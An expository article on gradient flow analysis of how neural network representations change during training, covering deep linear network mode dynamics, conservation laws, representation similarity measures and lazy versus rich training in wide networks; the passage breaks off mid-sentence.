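# Gradient flow analysis of how neural network representations change during training

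## What gradient flow is and what it measures

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that maps an input such as an image to an output such as a label. In between, each hidden layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which is that layer's representation of the input. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to their targets. This also changes the representations, usually in ways that make the task easier for later layers, although nobody programs those changes directly. One way to study them is gradient flow analysis, which replaces the small steps with continuous motion so that a training run can be described as the solution of a differential equation.

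The word "feature" has a less fixed meaning than "representation". Some authors use it for one component of the representation, others for a direction in activation space, and others for the function of the input that such a component computes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists a formal definition of "feature" among the field's open problems. In the derivation below, the feature is the hidden vector itself.

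### From gradient descent to gradient flow

Write θ for all the weights together, f(x) for the network's output on input x, and y(x) for the target. The squared loss is

L(θ) = ½ E[(y(x) − f(x))²],

where E is the average over the training inputs. The gradient ∇L collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

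θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

with η the step size, or learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit of this rule as η goes to zero:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size η, so a thousand steps of size 0.01 cover ten units of time. Most real training estimates the gradient from small random batches of data and often rescales it separately for each weight, neither of which the plain equation includes.

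The loss never increases under gradient flow, because the chain rule gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², but it can increase under gradient descent. For a single weight w with loss ½λw², the flow shrinks w as e^(−λt), while each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is 0.01, a hundred steps leave 36.6% of the starting value, and the flow leaves 36.8% over the equivalent time. When ηλ exceeds 2, gradient descent flips the sign of w and increases its magnitude at every step, so the flow no longer approximates gradient descent.

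"Gradient flow" also commonly refers to a different subject, how gradients pass backwards through the layers of a deep network, where they can vanish or explode.

### How a hidden feature moves

The smallest network with a representation worth the name has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity:

h(x) = Wx, f(x) = a·h(x).

W is a matrix of input weights and a is a vector of output weights. Let r(x) = y(x) − f(x) be the residual, the part of the target that the network still gets wrong. Nudging the entry Wᵢⱼ changes f(x) by aᵢxⱼ times the nudge, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that entry is −E[r(x) aᵢ xⱼ]. Gradient flow reverses the sign, and all the entries together give

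dW/dt = E[r(x) a xᵀ].

Now take any input x′, from the training set or not. Its representation is Wx′, and x′ itself does not change, so

dh(x′)/dt = a E[r(x) (x·x′)].

The hidden vector for x′ moves along the output weights a. Its speed depends on the remaining errors on the training inputs, each weighted by that input's inner product with x′. The motion stops when the errors reach zero. If x′ is at right angles to every training input, its hidden vector never moves.

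For example, let a = (1, 2), and let there be two training inputs, (1, 0) with residual 0.5 and (0, 1) with residual −0.2. For x′ = (1, 1), the average of residual times inner product is ½(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15, so the representation moves with velocity (0.15, 0.30). For x′ = (1, −1), the negative residual is multiplied by a negative inner product, so the average is ½(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 and the velocity is (0.35, 0.70). Both velocities are multiples of a. With a single output and fixed a, this is true for every input, so the matrix W changes only by a matrix of rank one over a whole run.

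If a trains as well, the formula still holds at each instant, but a also changes direction, following da/dt = E[r(x) h(x)]. The features and the output weights then affect each other's changes. The output on x′ changes at the rate E[r(x)(‖a‖² x·x′ + h(x)·h(x′))]. The factor multiplying the residual r(x) is this network's neural tangent kernel (NTK), which determines how training on one input changes the output on another.

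A nonlinearity adds one more factor. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees*, study a network whose hidden neurons pass their input hᵢ through an activation function σ. They train the hidden weights and hold each output weight cᵢ fixed. In the notation above, and up to constants, their equation is

dhᵢ(x′)/dt = cᵢ Σ r(x) σ′(hᵢ(x)) G(x, x′),

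with the sum over training inputs and G a similarity between inputs. (They define the error as output minus target, hence a minus sign in their version.) The new factor σ′ is the slope of the activation function. A neuron whose activation is flat at some training input gets no push from that input, however large the error. For sufficiently wide networks, Chen and colleagues also prove that the training loss falls to zero exponentially fast, under conditions on the inputs and the size of the output weights. That is a strong result about the loss, and it leaves open which features the network has when the loss gets there.

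The same structure holds at any layer of practically any architecture. Chizat and Netrapalli (2023), in *The Feature Speed Formula*, write b for the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's features and show that the features move with velocity −Kb. K is a matrix built from the derivatives of those features with respect to all earlier weights. Their formula for the speed follows in a few lines:

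speed of the features = (loss decrease due to earlier weights) / (cos θ · ‖b‖),

where the numerator is a rate per unit of time and θ is the angle between the features' actual motion and −b, the direction that would lower the loss fastest if the features could move freely. In the linear network above, with a single training input, the angle is zero. In a deep network it need not be. At random initialization, Chizat and Netrapalli find that cos θ shrinks like one over the square root of depth in plain networks with the common ReLU activation. Much of the feature motion in a very deep network of this kind is therefore sideways with respect to the loss. Residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input, avoid this if the added branches are scaled down suitably with depth.

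All these formulas give velocities, which don't show what a representation means. The expression a E[r(x)(x·x′)], for example, doesn't identify a direction as a detector of fur or of past-tense verbs. Simon and colleagues concede that the whole family of theories to which gradient flow belongs is too low-level to settle questions of semantic meaning on its own. The theories can determine how far a representation has moved and where to, provided there is a good way to measure this.

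### Measuring the change

According to Simon and colleagues, all sides agree that feature learning requires, at minimum, that the hidden activations on a given input change from their values at the start of training. This condition is weak, since the activations could change without becoming more useful. Researchers therefore use summary numbers to compare representations at two moments of training, and three of these numbers matter most here.

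**Principal angles** compare subspaces. For example, a layer's activations might vary mostly within one plane early in training and within another at the end. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the early plane, and the columns of V are the same for the late plane, then the singular values of UᵀV (the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its own axes) are the cosines of the principal angles. If U has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and V has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.866), then UᵀV is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, so the angles are 0° and 60°. The planes share a line, and one is tilted about it by 60° relative to the other. The angles depend only on the planes, not on which perpendicular vectors are chosen to span them, so they don't detect rotation within a plane or measure how much the activations vary along each direction.

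The calculation also works in a space with one coordinate per example instead of one per neuron, so it can compare networks that share no neurons. This version is canonical correlation analysis, an old statistical method. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that it generally can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are examples. The activations of each such layer generally span the whole space, so every angle between two of them is zero.

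**Effective rank** measures how many directions a representation uses. Ordinary rank counts every direction with any variation, however small. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (2026) illustrates the difference with two highly correlated Gaussian variables, whose covariance matrix has rank two but an effective rank only slightly above one. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) applies Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition to network activations. This definition divides each singular value of the activation matrix by the sum of all the singular values to get proportions pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Singular values of 1 and 1 give an effective rank of exactly 2, and values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75.

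*Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for a different quantity, the participation ratio, which uses squared singular values and would give 1.22 for the same 3 and 1. A reader who compares effective ranks across papers has to check which formula each one uses. Neither formula depends on where the directions point, so a network could replace all its features with others of the same strengths without changing either number.

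**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares representations through the similarities between examples. For each representation, subtract every neuron's mean and take the inner product of the activations for each pair of examples. The result is a square table, the kernel. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such tables, treated as long vectors. If X and Y hold the centred activations with one row per example, this comes to

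CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating the neurons or scaling all of them by the same factor leaves it unchanged, but stretching one direction does not. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this is the right set of indifferences for networks trained by gradient descent, because the dynamics of training themselves depend on the scale of directions. In their experiments CKA matched up corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, where the older indexes had failed. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) uses it to follow representations over the course of training.

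The three behave differently in a toy case. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations carry two uncorrelated patterns across the examples, at equal strength. First, one pattern triples in strength. From that state, either the pair of neurons rotates by a quarter turn, or a new, uncorrelated pattern replaces the weaker one at the same strength. The values in the table follow from the definitions, with angles taken in the space of examples.

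| Change | Principal angles | Effective rank | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern triples in strength | 0°, 0° | 2 → 1.75 | 0.78 |
| The neurons rotate by a quarter turn | 0°, 0° | 1.75 → 1.75 | 1.00 |
| A new pattern replaces the weaker one | 0°, 90° | 1.75 → 1.75 | 0.99 |

The rotation changes nothing in the table, although output weights connected only to the first neuron would now receive a different pattern. The replacement is perhaps more worrying. One feature has replaced another, yet CKA barely drops because the strong pattern dominates both kernels. A feature that a network has only begun to learn is weak, so CKA is a poor way to determine when it first appears.

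CKA can also understate similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that represent more features than they have neurons by packing them into overlapping directions. When two networks have identical features but independent random packings, CKA is roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of features, or about 0.1 for 100 neurons and 1,000 features. In the paper's simulations, pairs that shared only some of their features could score higher than more heavily compressed pairs that shared all of them. Liu and colleagues note that independent random packings are a worst case, and two checkpoints of one run will differ less than that. Still, a fall in CKA during training may mean that the network has new features or that it has rearranged the same ones.

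CKA also tends to approach 1, even for random data, when neurons far outnumber examples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias and recommends a debiased version. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) drops the normalization and uses the distance between the two centred kernels instead. No single measure seems likely to suit every purpose, and a claim that "the representation changed" means little unless the reader knows which measure, layer and examples it is based on.

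### What counts as an explanation

The velocity formula follows from the chain rule, so it holds for every run of gradient flow on the network it describes, whatever the data and whatever the network learns. Checking it against a training run would only test the code. To explain why a network acquired certain features, an analysis has to solve the equation, at least approximately, from the data, architecture, initial weights and step size, which are all known at the start. The solution should predict which features appear, in what order, when and how strongly, before anyone looks at the run. A formula with constants fitted to the finished run describes that run, which can be useful but achieves less than predicting it.

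For the linear network with fixed output weights, the theory makes predictions that a training run could contradict. Suppose a has length one, W starts at zero, and the inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. The target is y = x₁ + 3x₂. The network's coefficient on each coordinate then approaches its target value exponentially, at a rate equal to that coordinate's variance. It reaches half its final value at time 0.17 for x₁ and 0.69 for x₂, or at about steps 17 and 69 with a step size of 0.01. The network therefore learns the x₁ coefficient faster, even though x₂ has three times the weight in the target and accounts for more of the initial loss. In general, gradient descent converges first along the input directions of largest variance, a result Kornblith and colleagues credit to 1991 work by Yann LeCun and others. If the x₂ coefficient reached half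 its final value at step 20, the theory would be wrong, because it has no constant that could be adjusted to fit the run.

Timing and strength matter because order alone is cheap. A guess at the order of two features is right half the time.

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues called more broadly for a theory of deep learning that makes "falsifiable quantitative predictions" supported by simple, repeatable measurements. They also claim that such a theory is already emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. Their evidence includes exactly solvable networks, limits such as infinite width, and regularities that recur across architectures and tasks.

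This claim comes from people who work on the theory, and their own list of open problems gives reasons for caution. They know of no unified framework for networks that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, which includes nearly every network in use. They also address the objection that the objects now understood are primitive next to a large language model. They reply that building up to language models will take considerable time, and that partial theories are already useful. Gradient flow also assumes that training with finite steps stays close to the continuous limit. Simon and colleagues treat this as part of a broader belief, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks approximate idealized ones with infinite size and vanishing step size. They say the hypothesis has yet to be made precise or proven.

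## Deep linear networks: features learned one at a time

A linear network approaches its targets exponentially when only its input weights train. When both layers train, how fast each layer's weights change depends on the weights of the other, so the equations become nonlinear even though the network still computes a linear function. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found starting weights for which these equations have an exact solution. From these weights, the network learns its features one after another, in an order that depends on the data. Each feature is a mode, which consists of one input direction, one output direction, and the hidden direction that connects them.

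### Splitting the network into modes

Let f(x) = W₂W₁x, now with several outputs, and let M = E[y xᵀ] be the correlation matrix between inputs and targets. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which means that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, E[x xᵀ] = I. Gradient flow on the squared loss is then

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁), τ dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

The constant τ sets the unit of time, and τ = 1 gives the same units as before.

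The singular value decomposition writes M as a sum of simple pieces, M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the v's are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, the u's are the same in output space, and each σ measures how strongly its pair varies together. A task-aligned start gives each piece its own channel through the hidden layer. Choose perpendicular unit vectors r₁, r₂, … among the hidden neurons and set

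W₁ = a₁r₁v₁ᵀ + a₂r₂v₂ᵀ + …, W₂ = b₁u₁r₁ᵀ + b₂u₂r₂ᵀ + ….

The input direction v₁ now feeds only r₁, which feeds only u₁. The error M − W₂W₁ has the same form, with coefficients σ − ab. Substituting all this into the flow gives, for each mode separately,

τ da/dt = b(σ − ab), τ db/dt = a(σ − ab).

No term mixes one mode with another, so the channels stay separate throughout training. If the two layers also start with equal strength, a = b, then they remain equal, and the product s = ab obeys

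τ ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s) = 2s(σ − s).

Growth is slow at first because s is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The quickest way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio s/(σ − s), the learned part over the unlearned part. Its logarithm increases at the constant rate 2σ/τ, so

s(t) = σ e^(2σt/τ) / (e^(2σt/τ) − 1 + σ/s₀),

which is an S-shaped curve from s₀ up to σ. The mode reaches half strength when the ratio equals one, at

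t½ = (τ/2σ) ln((σ − s₀)/s₀).

For example, suppose σ = 3 for one mode and σ = 1 for another, with s₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1. The formula predicts that the strong mode reaches half strength at ln(2999)/6, or about 1.33, and the weak mode at ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. At time 2, the network has learned 98% of the strong mode and 5% of the weak one.

The component of h(x) along r is √s times the component of x along v, so each feature in the hidden layer grows as the square root of its mode's strength. In the example, the hidden layer's effective rank (in Roy and Vetterli's version) starts at 2 because both modes are equally weak, falls to about 1.34 around time 1.4, and recovers to 1.93. The principal angles between the early and late hidden subspaces stay at zero because both directions are in place from the start and only their strengths change. An analysis that assumes an aligned start therefore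 can't explain how the network finds the right directions, which is one of the more interesting questions about features.

A network with N hidden neurons can represent at most N modes. Saxe and colleagues note that when there are more than N modes, the only stable fixed point contains the N strongest. The other fixed points are saddles, which the flow can approach and then leave.

### Smaller starts, deeper networks

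A smaller initial strength s₀ lengthens the wait before each mode grows but doesn't change how long the growth takes. A mode rises from 10% to 90% of full strength in a time of ln(81)/(2σ), which is 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one. The wait grows as ln(1/s₀)/(2σ), so reducing s₀ delays weak modes more. In the example, each tenfold reduction adds about 0.77 to the gap between the two waits. As s₀ approaches zero, the ratio of the weak mode's wait to the strong mode's approaches the ratio of the strong mode's σ to the weak mode's, which is three here.

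Depth has a larger effect. Saxe and colleagues extend the aligned start to L weight matrices, all with equal strength in a given mode, and find

τ ds/dt = L s^(2 − 2/L) (σ − s).

With L = 1 the factor in front disappears and every mode approaches its target at the same exponential rate. With L = 2 it gives the S-curve above. With more layers the early growth is slower still, and the wait becomes roughly 1/((L − 2) σ s₀^(1 − 2/L)), a power of the starting strength instead of a logarithm. Integrating the equation gives these half-strength times for τ = 1:

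| Weight matrices | Starting strength s₀ | σ = 3 | σ = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | under 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.14 | 9.14 | 6.01 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 33.1 | 99.1 | 66.0 |

In the one-matrix row, the same data and loss produce no ordering, so the staged learning comes from multiplying layers together. Simon and colleagues list small initial weights, depth, noise from small batches and an explicit penalty on large weights among the factors known to strengthen this preference for strong modes.

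The long waits in deep networks aren't inevitable. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and picked the fastest of twenty learning rates for each depth. From a decoupled start, the number of iterations levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell in proportion to one over the depth. With scaled Gaussian starting weights, training time grew with depth. A product of many Gaussian matrices shrinks most directions almost to zero, which leaves most modes with a tiny starting strength. Random orthogonal matrices don't have this problem, and training time with them did not grow with depth.

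The order also depends on the training rule, so the theorem that gradient flow learns strong features first does not carry over to every optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives different dynamics for linear networks trained with Muon, an optimizer whose idealized form replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with an orthogonalized version, in which all the nonzero singular values equal one. In the two-mode example, orthogonalizing removes the factor b(σ − ab) from the equation for a, so a and b both grow at unit speed until the mode is complete. The weak mode finishes first because it has less far to grow. It reaches half strength at about 0.68, while the strong mode does so at about 1.19.

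### How far the exact solution reaches

Real networks start from random weights, which mix the channels. Modes then compete for hidden directions, and extra terms in the equations push different modes towards perpendicular directions. Saxe and colleagues tested the formula by training a linear network from small random weights on 32 perpendicular inputs, each paired with 1,000 output properties generated from a branching tree. The formula approximated the simulated curves reasonably well, though competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. It also roughly matched a network with the S-shaped tanh activation on the same task, though they caution that the match probably depends on the problem. They reason that a tanh network with small weights is nearly linear, so the solution may describe its early training and should become less accurate later.

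Random starts cause so little trouble partly because the half-strength time depends on s₀ only through a logarithm. A factor-of-two error in s₀ moves the weak mode's half-strength time by only 0.35. Small random weights also tend to turn towards the task's directions before the loss falls much, which researchers call silent alignment.

Whitening is a more serious restriction, since natural data are rarely white. The modes still separate if the input correlations align with the v's. A mode whose input direction has variance c then obeys τ ds/dt = 2s(σ − cs) and ends at σ/c. Saxe and colleagues found that this alignment held approximately on MNIST, but it won't hold in general. As *Compressive Sensing* (2026) points out, fully connected linear networks are harder to analyse than networks of diagonal matrices because matrix products don't commute, so the singular vectors of the product usually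 change along with the singular values.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) applied the solution to the psychological question of why children generally learn broad categories before fine ones. Earlier simulations had found the same pattern in the hidden layers of nonlinear networks. They argue that a linear network is enough to produce this pattern.

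A small variant of their example shows why. The items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each with its own input neuron. All four can grow, the two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Each item thus has three properties, and shares two with its closest relative and one with each of the other two items. The singular values of this table of properties are √7, √3, 1 and 1. The first mode treats all the items alike, the second separates animals from plants, and the last two separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. With s₀ = 0.001 and the loss summed over the items, the modes reach half strength at times 1.49, 2.15, 3.45 and 3.45. The hidden vectors start together, split into animals and plants, and later split into individual items.

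The same solution predicts a temporary mistake. The network's answer to "can a salmon fly?" is a sum over modes. When fully learned, the general mode contributes +¼, the animal mode another +¼, and the canary-salmon mode −½. The network learns the canary-salmon mode last, so its answer rises from about zero to 0.38 around time 2.6 and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this to the false beliefs that children sometimes hold and could not have learned from direct experience. A single-layer network never makes this kind of error, because it learns every mode on the same schedule.

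The paper also works out when a category is strong enough for the network to learn at all. Suppose that a category covers K items and J properties in a noisy table of N items by P properties. A property belonging to the category appears with probability p in its members, and the background rate is q. The network can pick out the category only if

[(p − q)²/(q(1 − q))] · KJ/√(NP) > 1.

When the first factor is one, a category of 40 items and 40 properties in a 1,000 by 1,600 table has a value of about 1.26, which is above the threshold. The network doesn't learn a category whose value is below the threshold.

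Whether the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones depends on the data as well as the learning dynamics. The network learns broad distinctions first when they have larger singular values, as they do for data generated by a branching tree in which properties occasionally mutate. Saxe and colleagues construct other similarity patterns in which intermediate categories, such as "bird", have the largest singular values, and the network learns those first. The comparison with children is qualitative: the theory explains how a simple learner could show these learning patterns, but it does not show that children learn this way.

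### What the flow conserves

All of the curves above assume that the two layers start with equal strength. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on a quantity that gradient flow leaves unchanged. Write R for the matrix that multiplies the weights in the flow, which is M − W₂W₁ for whitened inputs. Then

τ d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = W₂ᵀRW₁ᵀ + W₁RᵀW₂,

and the derivative of W₂ᵀW₂ is exactly the same expression. The difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ therefore stays at its starting value. The argument doesn't require aligned weights, whitened inputs or even the squared loss. When the difference is zero the network is balanced, and it stays balanced.

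The reason is a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss has no slope along that direction. Each such symmetry yields a conserved quantity, as in physics. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) showed in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* that such networks have no independent conservation laws beyond those already known.

Gradient descent takes finite steps, which slightly break the conservation of a² − b². For a single mode, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(σ − ab)², where η is the learning rate. A balanced mode therefore stays balanced, while an unbalanced one drifts towards balance by an amount of order η² per step. *Neural Mechanics* (Yamins, Tanaka and colleagues, 2020) develops corrections of this kind for practical networks and tests them on VGG-16, an image classifier.

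Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the flow for a broader family of starts, in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI. Positive λ means that the output layer starts stronger, and negative λ the reverse. For a single aligned mode, b² − a² = λ, and since (a² + b²)² = (b² − a²)² + 4a²b², the equation becomes

τ ds/dt = √(λ² + 4s²) (σ − s).

At λ = 0 this is the earlier S-curve. When |λ| is large, the square root is almost constant and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the rate |λ|/τ, as in a single-layer network. At λ = 2, the two modes of the running example reach half strength at 0.27 and 0.33. The order is the same as before, but the gap shrinks from 2.12 to about 0.07, which would be hard to see in a noisy run.

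Imbalance also changes the network's final hidden representation. In the example, the trained network computes the same function for any λ, but the ratio of the squared strengths of its two hidden features is 3 to 1 at λ = 0, 5.2 to 1 at λ = 2, and 1.7 to 1 at λ = −2. According to Dominé and colleagues, layers that start large remain generic, while layers that start small take on the structure of the task. With a large positive λ, the hidden features are small but well organized, yet the neural tangent kernel changes so little that someone looking only at the kernel would conclude that the network had learned no features.

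Their general solution doesn't require aligned weights. It follows a larger matrix that contains W₂W₁, W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ, and this matrix obeys a matrix Riccati equation, which has a known exact solution. W₁ᵀW₁ determines the inner product between the hidden vectors of any two inputs, so the solution gives the geometry of the hidden layer at every moment, including any rotation of the singular vectors. It still requires whitened inputs, λ-balanced weights, and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Dominé and colleagues don't expect the large-λ behavior to carry over to nonlinear networks, where a strong output layer can instead make the features change rapidly.

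Exact balance (λ = 0) can prevent a network from reversing an association it has learned. Suppose the network must now learn the opposite association, so that s starts negative while σ is positive. At λ = 0, s changes at speed 2|s|(σ − s)/τ, which vanishes as s approaches zero, so s never becomes positive. With any other λ, the speed at s = 0 is |λ|σ/τ, so s crosses zero and the network learns the reversed association.

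### When the input-output map has an equation of its own

In the balanced, aligned case, the current strength s is all one needs to know to predict its future. It would be convenient if this were true more generally, so that the network's input-output map determined its own motion without any reference to the separate layers. Write the map as Z = UVᵀ, with U = W₂ and V = W₁ᵀ, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. Gradient flow on U and V gives

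dZ/dt = −(UUᵀG + GVVᵀ).

The speed of Z depends on UUᵀ and VVᵀ, which can differ between pairs of layers with the same product, so Z alone does not determine its speed. For instance, a mode with σ = 1 and s₀ = 0.001 reaches half strength at time 3.45 if it starts with a = b, but at about 2.90 if it starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0.01. The same issue arises in deeper networks. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) writes the velocity of a single-output network's overall weights as the negative gradient for a shallow network, multiplied by a matrix that depends on the separate layers.

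Some work on this question calls Z the "representation", although Z is the whole input-output map and not the hidden vector. The matrix VVᵀ = W₁ᵀW₁ describes the geometry of the hidden features. If Z determines VVᵀ, then the input-output map also determines that geometry.

For balanced weights it does. Since UᵀU = VᵀV, the product ZZᵀ = U(VᵀV)Uᵀ equals (UUᵀ)², so UUᵀ is the matrix square root of ZZᵀ. By the same argument VVᵀ is the square root of ZᵀZ, and

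dZ/dt = −(√(ZZᵀ) G + G √(ZᵀZ)).

Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, call such a motion intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on Z and on quantities fixed at the start. They prove that the λ-balanced starts also have this property. Under a somewhat stronger definition, they show that no other starts do when the factors have full rank and the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output layers. The exception is the scalar case, with one input and one output, where every start gives a closed equation at any hidden width because the conserved quantities supply the missing information. In the example above, a² − b² distinguishes the two starts.

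ReLU networks have one advantage here, since Marcotte and colleagues show that for almost any initialization, a closed equation holds locally for a variable that records the product of weights along each path through the network. But this variable and the conserved quantities together determine every weight, so it simplifies the problem much less than Z would.

*When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) takes up the case of wider hidden layers, which their paper left open. The main condition concerns the eigenvalues of the conserved matrix UᵀU − VᵀV. In a sufficiently wide network with n outputs and m inputs, a typical initialization gives this matrix n positive eigenvalues, m negative ones, and zeros for the rest. Tao proves that Z then has its own equation only if all the positive eigenvalues are equal and all the negative ones are equal. The other exceptions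 require equally special initializations. Random weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy such conditions with probability zero, unless n = m = 1, when there is only one eigenvalue of each sign.

Tao's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026. It discloses that AI tools helped develop the arguments and that the checks on them don't amount to verification by human experts, so the theorem deserves some caution until others have checked the proofs. Its standard is also demanding, because one rule must give the exact response of Z to every smooth loss from the same start, whereas a training run has only one loss. The paper explicitly leaves open approximate closure and simpler descriptions under a specific loss.

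Approximate closure is probably common. If the hidden layer is much wider than the input and output layers, the rows within each of the random matrices U and V are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the positive eigenvalues cluster together, as do the negative ones. With ten inputs, ten outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, the spread should be around a tenth. If the starting weights are small instead, the conserved matrix is tiny compared with Z once the modes have grown, so the balanced equation should then be a good approximation. It is least reliable during the initial wait, when Z is also tiny, which is when the gap between 2.90 and 3.45 arises.

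We can always describe the dynamics exactly if we track more than Z. The matrix that contains Z, UUᵀ and VVᵀ follows a closed equation from any starting point, because its motion depends only on itself and on G, which is a function of Z. An exact account of how a typical wide network's output changes therefore has to include the geometry of the hidden layer.

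## Very wide networks: when features stay fixed and when they move

In very wide networks, one common way of scaling the weights keeps the geometry of the hidden layer constant during training. Gradient flow can then be solved completely, even when the network is nonlinear. The drawback is that the hidden features barely move. Under a different scaling, equally wide networks do learn features, but the equations are much harder to solve.

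### The neural tangent kernel

Take any network f(x) with weights θ and training inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Summing the squared loss over the inputs instead of averaging it changes only the unit of time, and gradient flow becomes dθ/dt = Σ r(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. By the chain rule, the output on any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x)·dθ/dt = Σ K(x, xᵢ) r(xᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

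K is the general form of the neural tangent kernel introduced earlier for a small linear network. The equation holds for any architecture, but *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that K looks hopeless to work with. It sums over every weight in the network, depends on the random initial weights, and changes as the weights change.

The residuals on the n training inputs form a vector r that obeys dr/dt = −Kr, where K is the n by n matrix of kernel values. If K stays constant, the component of r along each eigenvector of K decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. For example, suppose there are two training inputs, with kernel values of 1 for each input with itself and 0.8 between them. The average of the two residuals shrinks as e^(−1.8t), halving by time 0.39, and their difference shrinks as e^(−0.2t), halving by time 3.47. The network therefore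 learns the average of the two targets much faster than the difference between them.

The final output is also known in advance:

f(x) → f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀ is the starting output and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is kernel regression, an older method that predicts from similarities to the training examples. If the targets in the example are 1 and 0, and the network starts with zero output, then a new input with kernel values 0.9 and 0.8 ends up with an output of 0.72.

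The fixed-kernel theory does not account for changes inside the network during training. Simon and colleagues say that it accurately predicts test error and explains why typical architectures favor simple functions, but that it often overestimates how many examples a network needs because it leaves out feature learning.

### Why one scaling freezes the features

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

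f(x) = c Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is the activation function and c is a fixed output multiplier. Suppose that the inputs have length about one, and that the output weights aᵢ and the hidden values wᵢ·x start as random numbers of size about one with mean zero. Differentiating gives

K(x, x′) = c² Σ [φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′) x·x′].

The sum has m terms of size about one, so K is about c²m. Residuals shrink at a rate set by K, so training takes a time of about 1/(c²m). Meanwhile each neuron's weights move at a speed of about c, because the multiplier c appears once in their gradient. Over the whole run they move by

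c · 1/(c²m) = 1/(cm).

When a network with m hidden neurons scales its output by c = 1/√m, each neuron's weights move a distance of about 1/√m during training, which vanishes as the network gets wider. With c = 1/m, the distance is about one at every width. For a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, the estimated distances are therefore 0.01 with the first scaling and one with the second.

| Quantity | c = 1/√m | c = 1/m |
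|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Size of the starting output | 1 | 0.01 |
| Training time | 1 | 10,000 |
| Change in each neuron's hidden value | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, every neuron changes by only about 1%, yet the output changes as much as training requires. The neurons' initial contributions to the output have random signs and mostly cancel, whereas gradient flow moves all the neurons so that their effects on the output add up. Each term of the kernel also changes by about 1%, but many of these changes cancel, so the whole kernel changes by less. Researchers call this lazy training. The second column shows rich training, in which the features change. Multiplying the learning rate by m fixes its long training time.

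Simon and colleagues explain that the lazy scaling follows from the usual rule for random starting weights, which scales them as one over the square root of the width so that signals neither vanish nor explode.

Width is not the underlying cause, however. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that laziness comes from the scale of the output, and that essentially any model whose output starts near zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough number. They compare the relative fall in the loss after one small step with the relative change in ∇f. For the squared loss, training is lazy when

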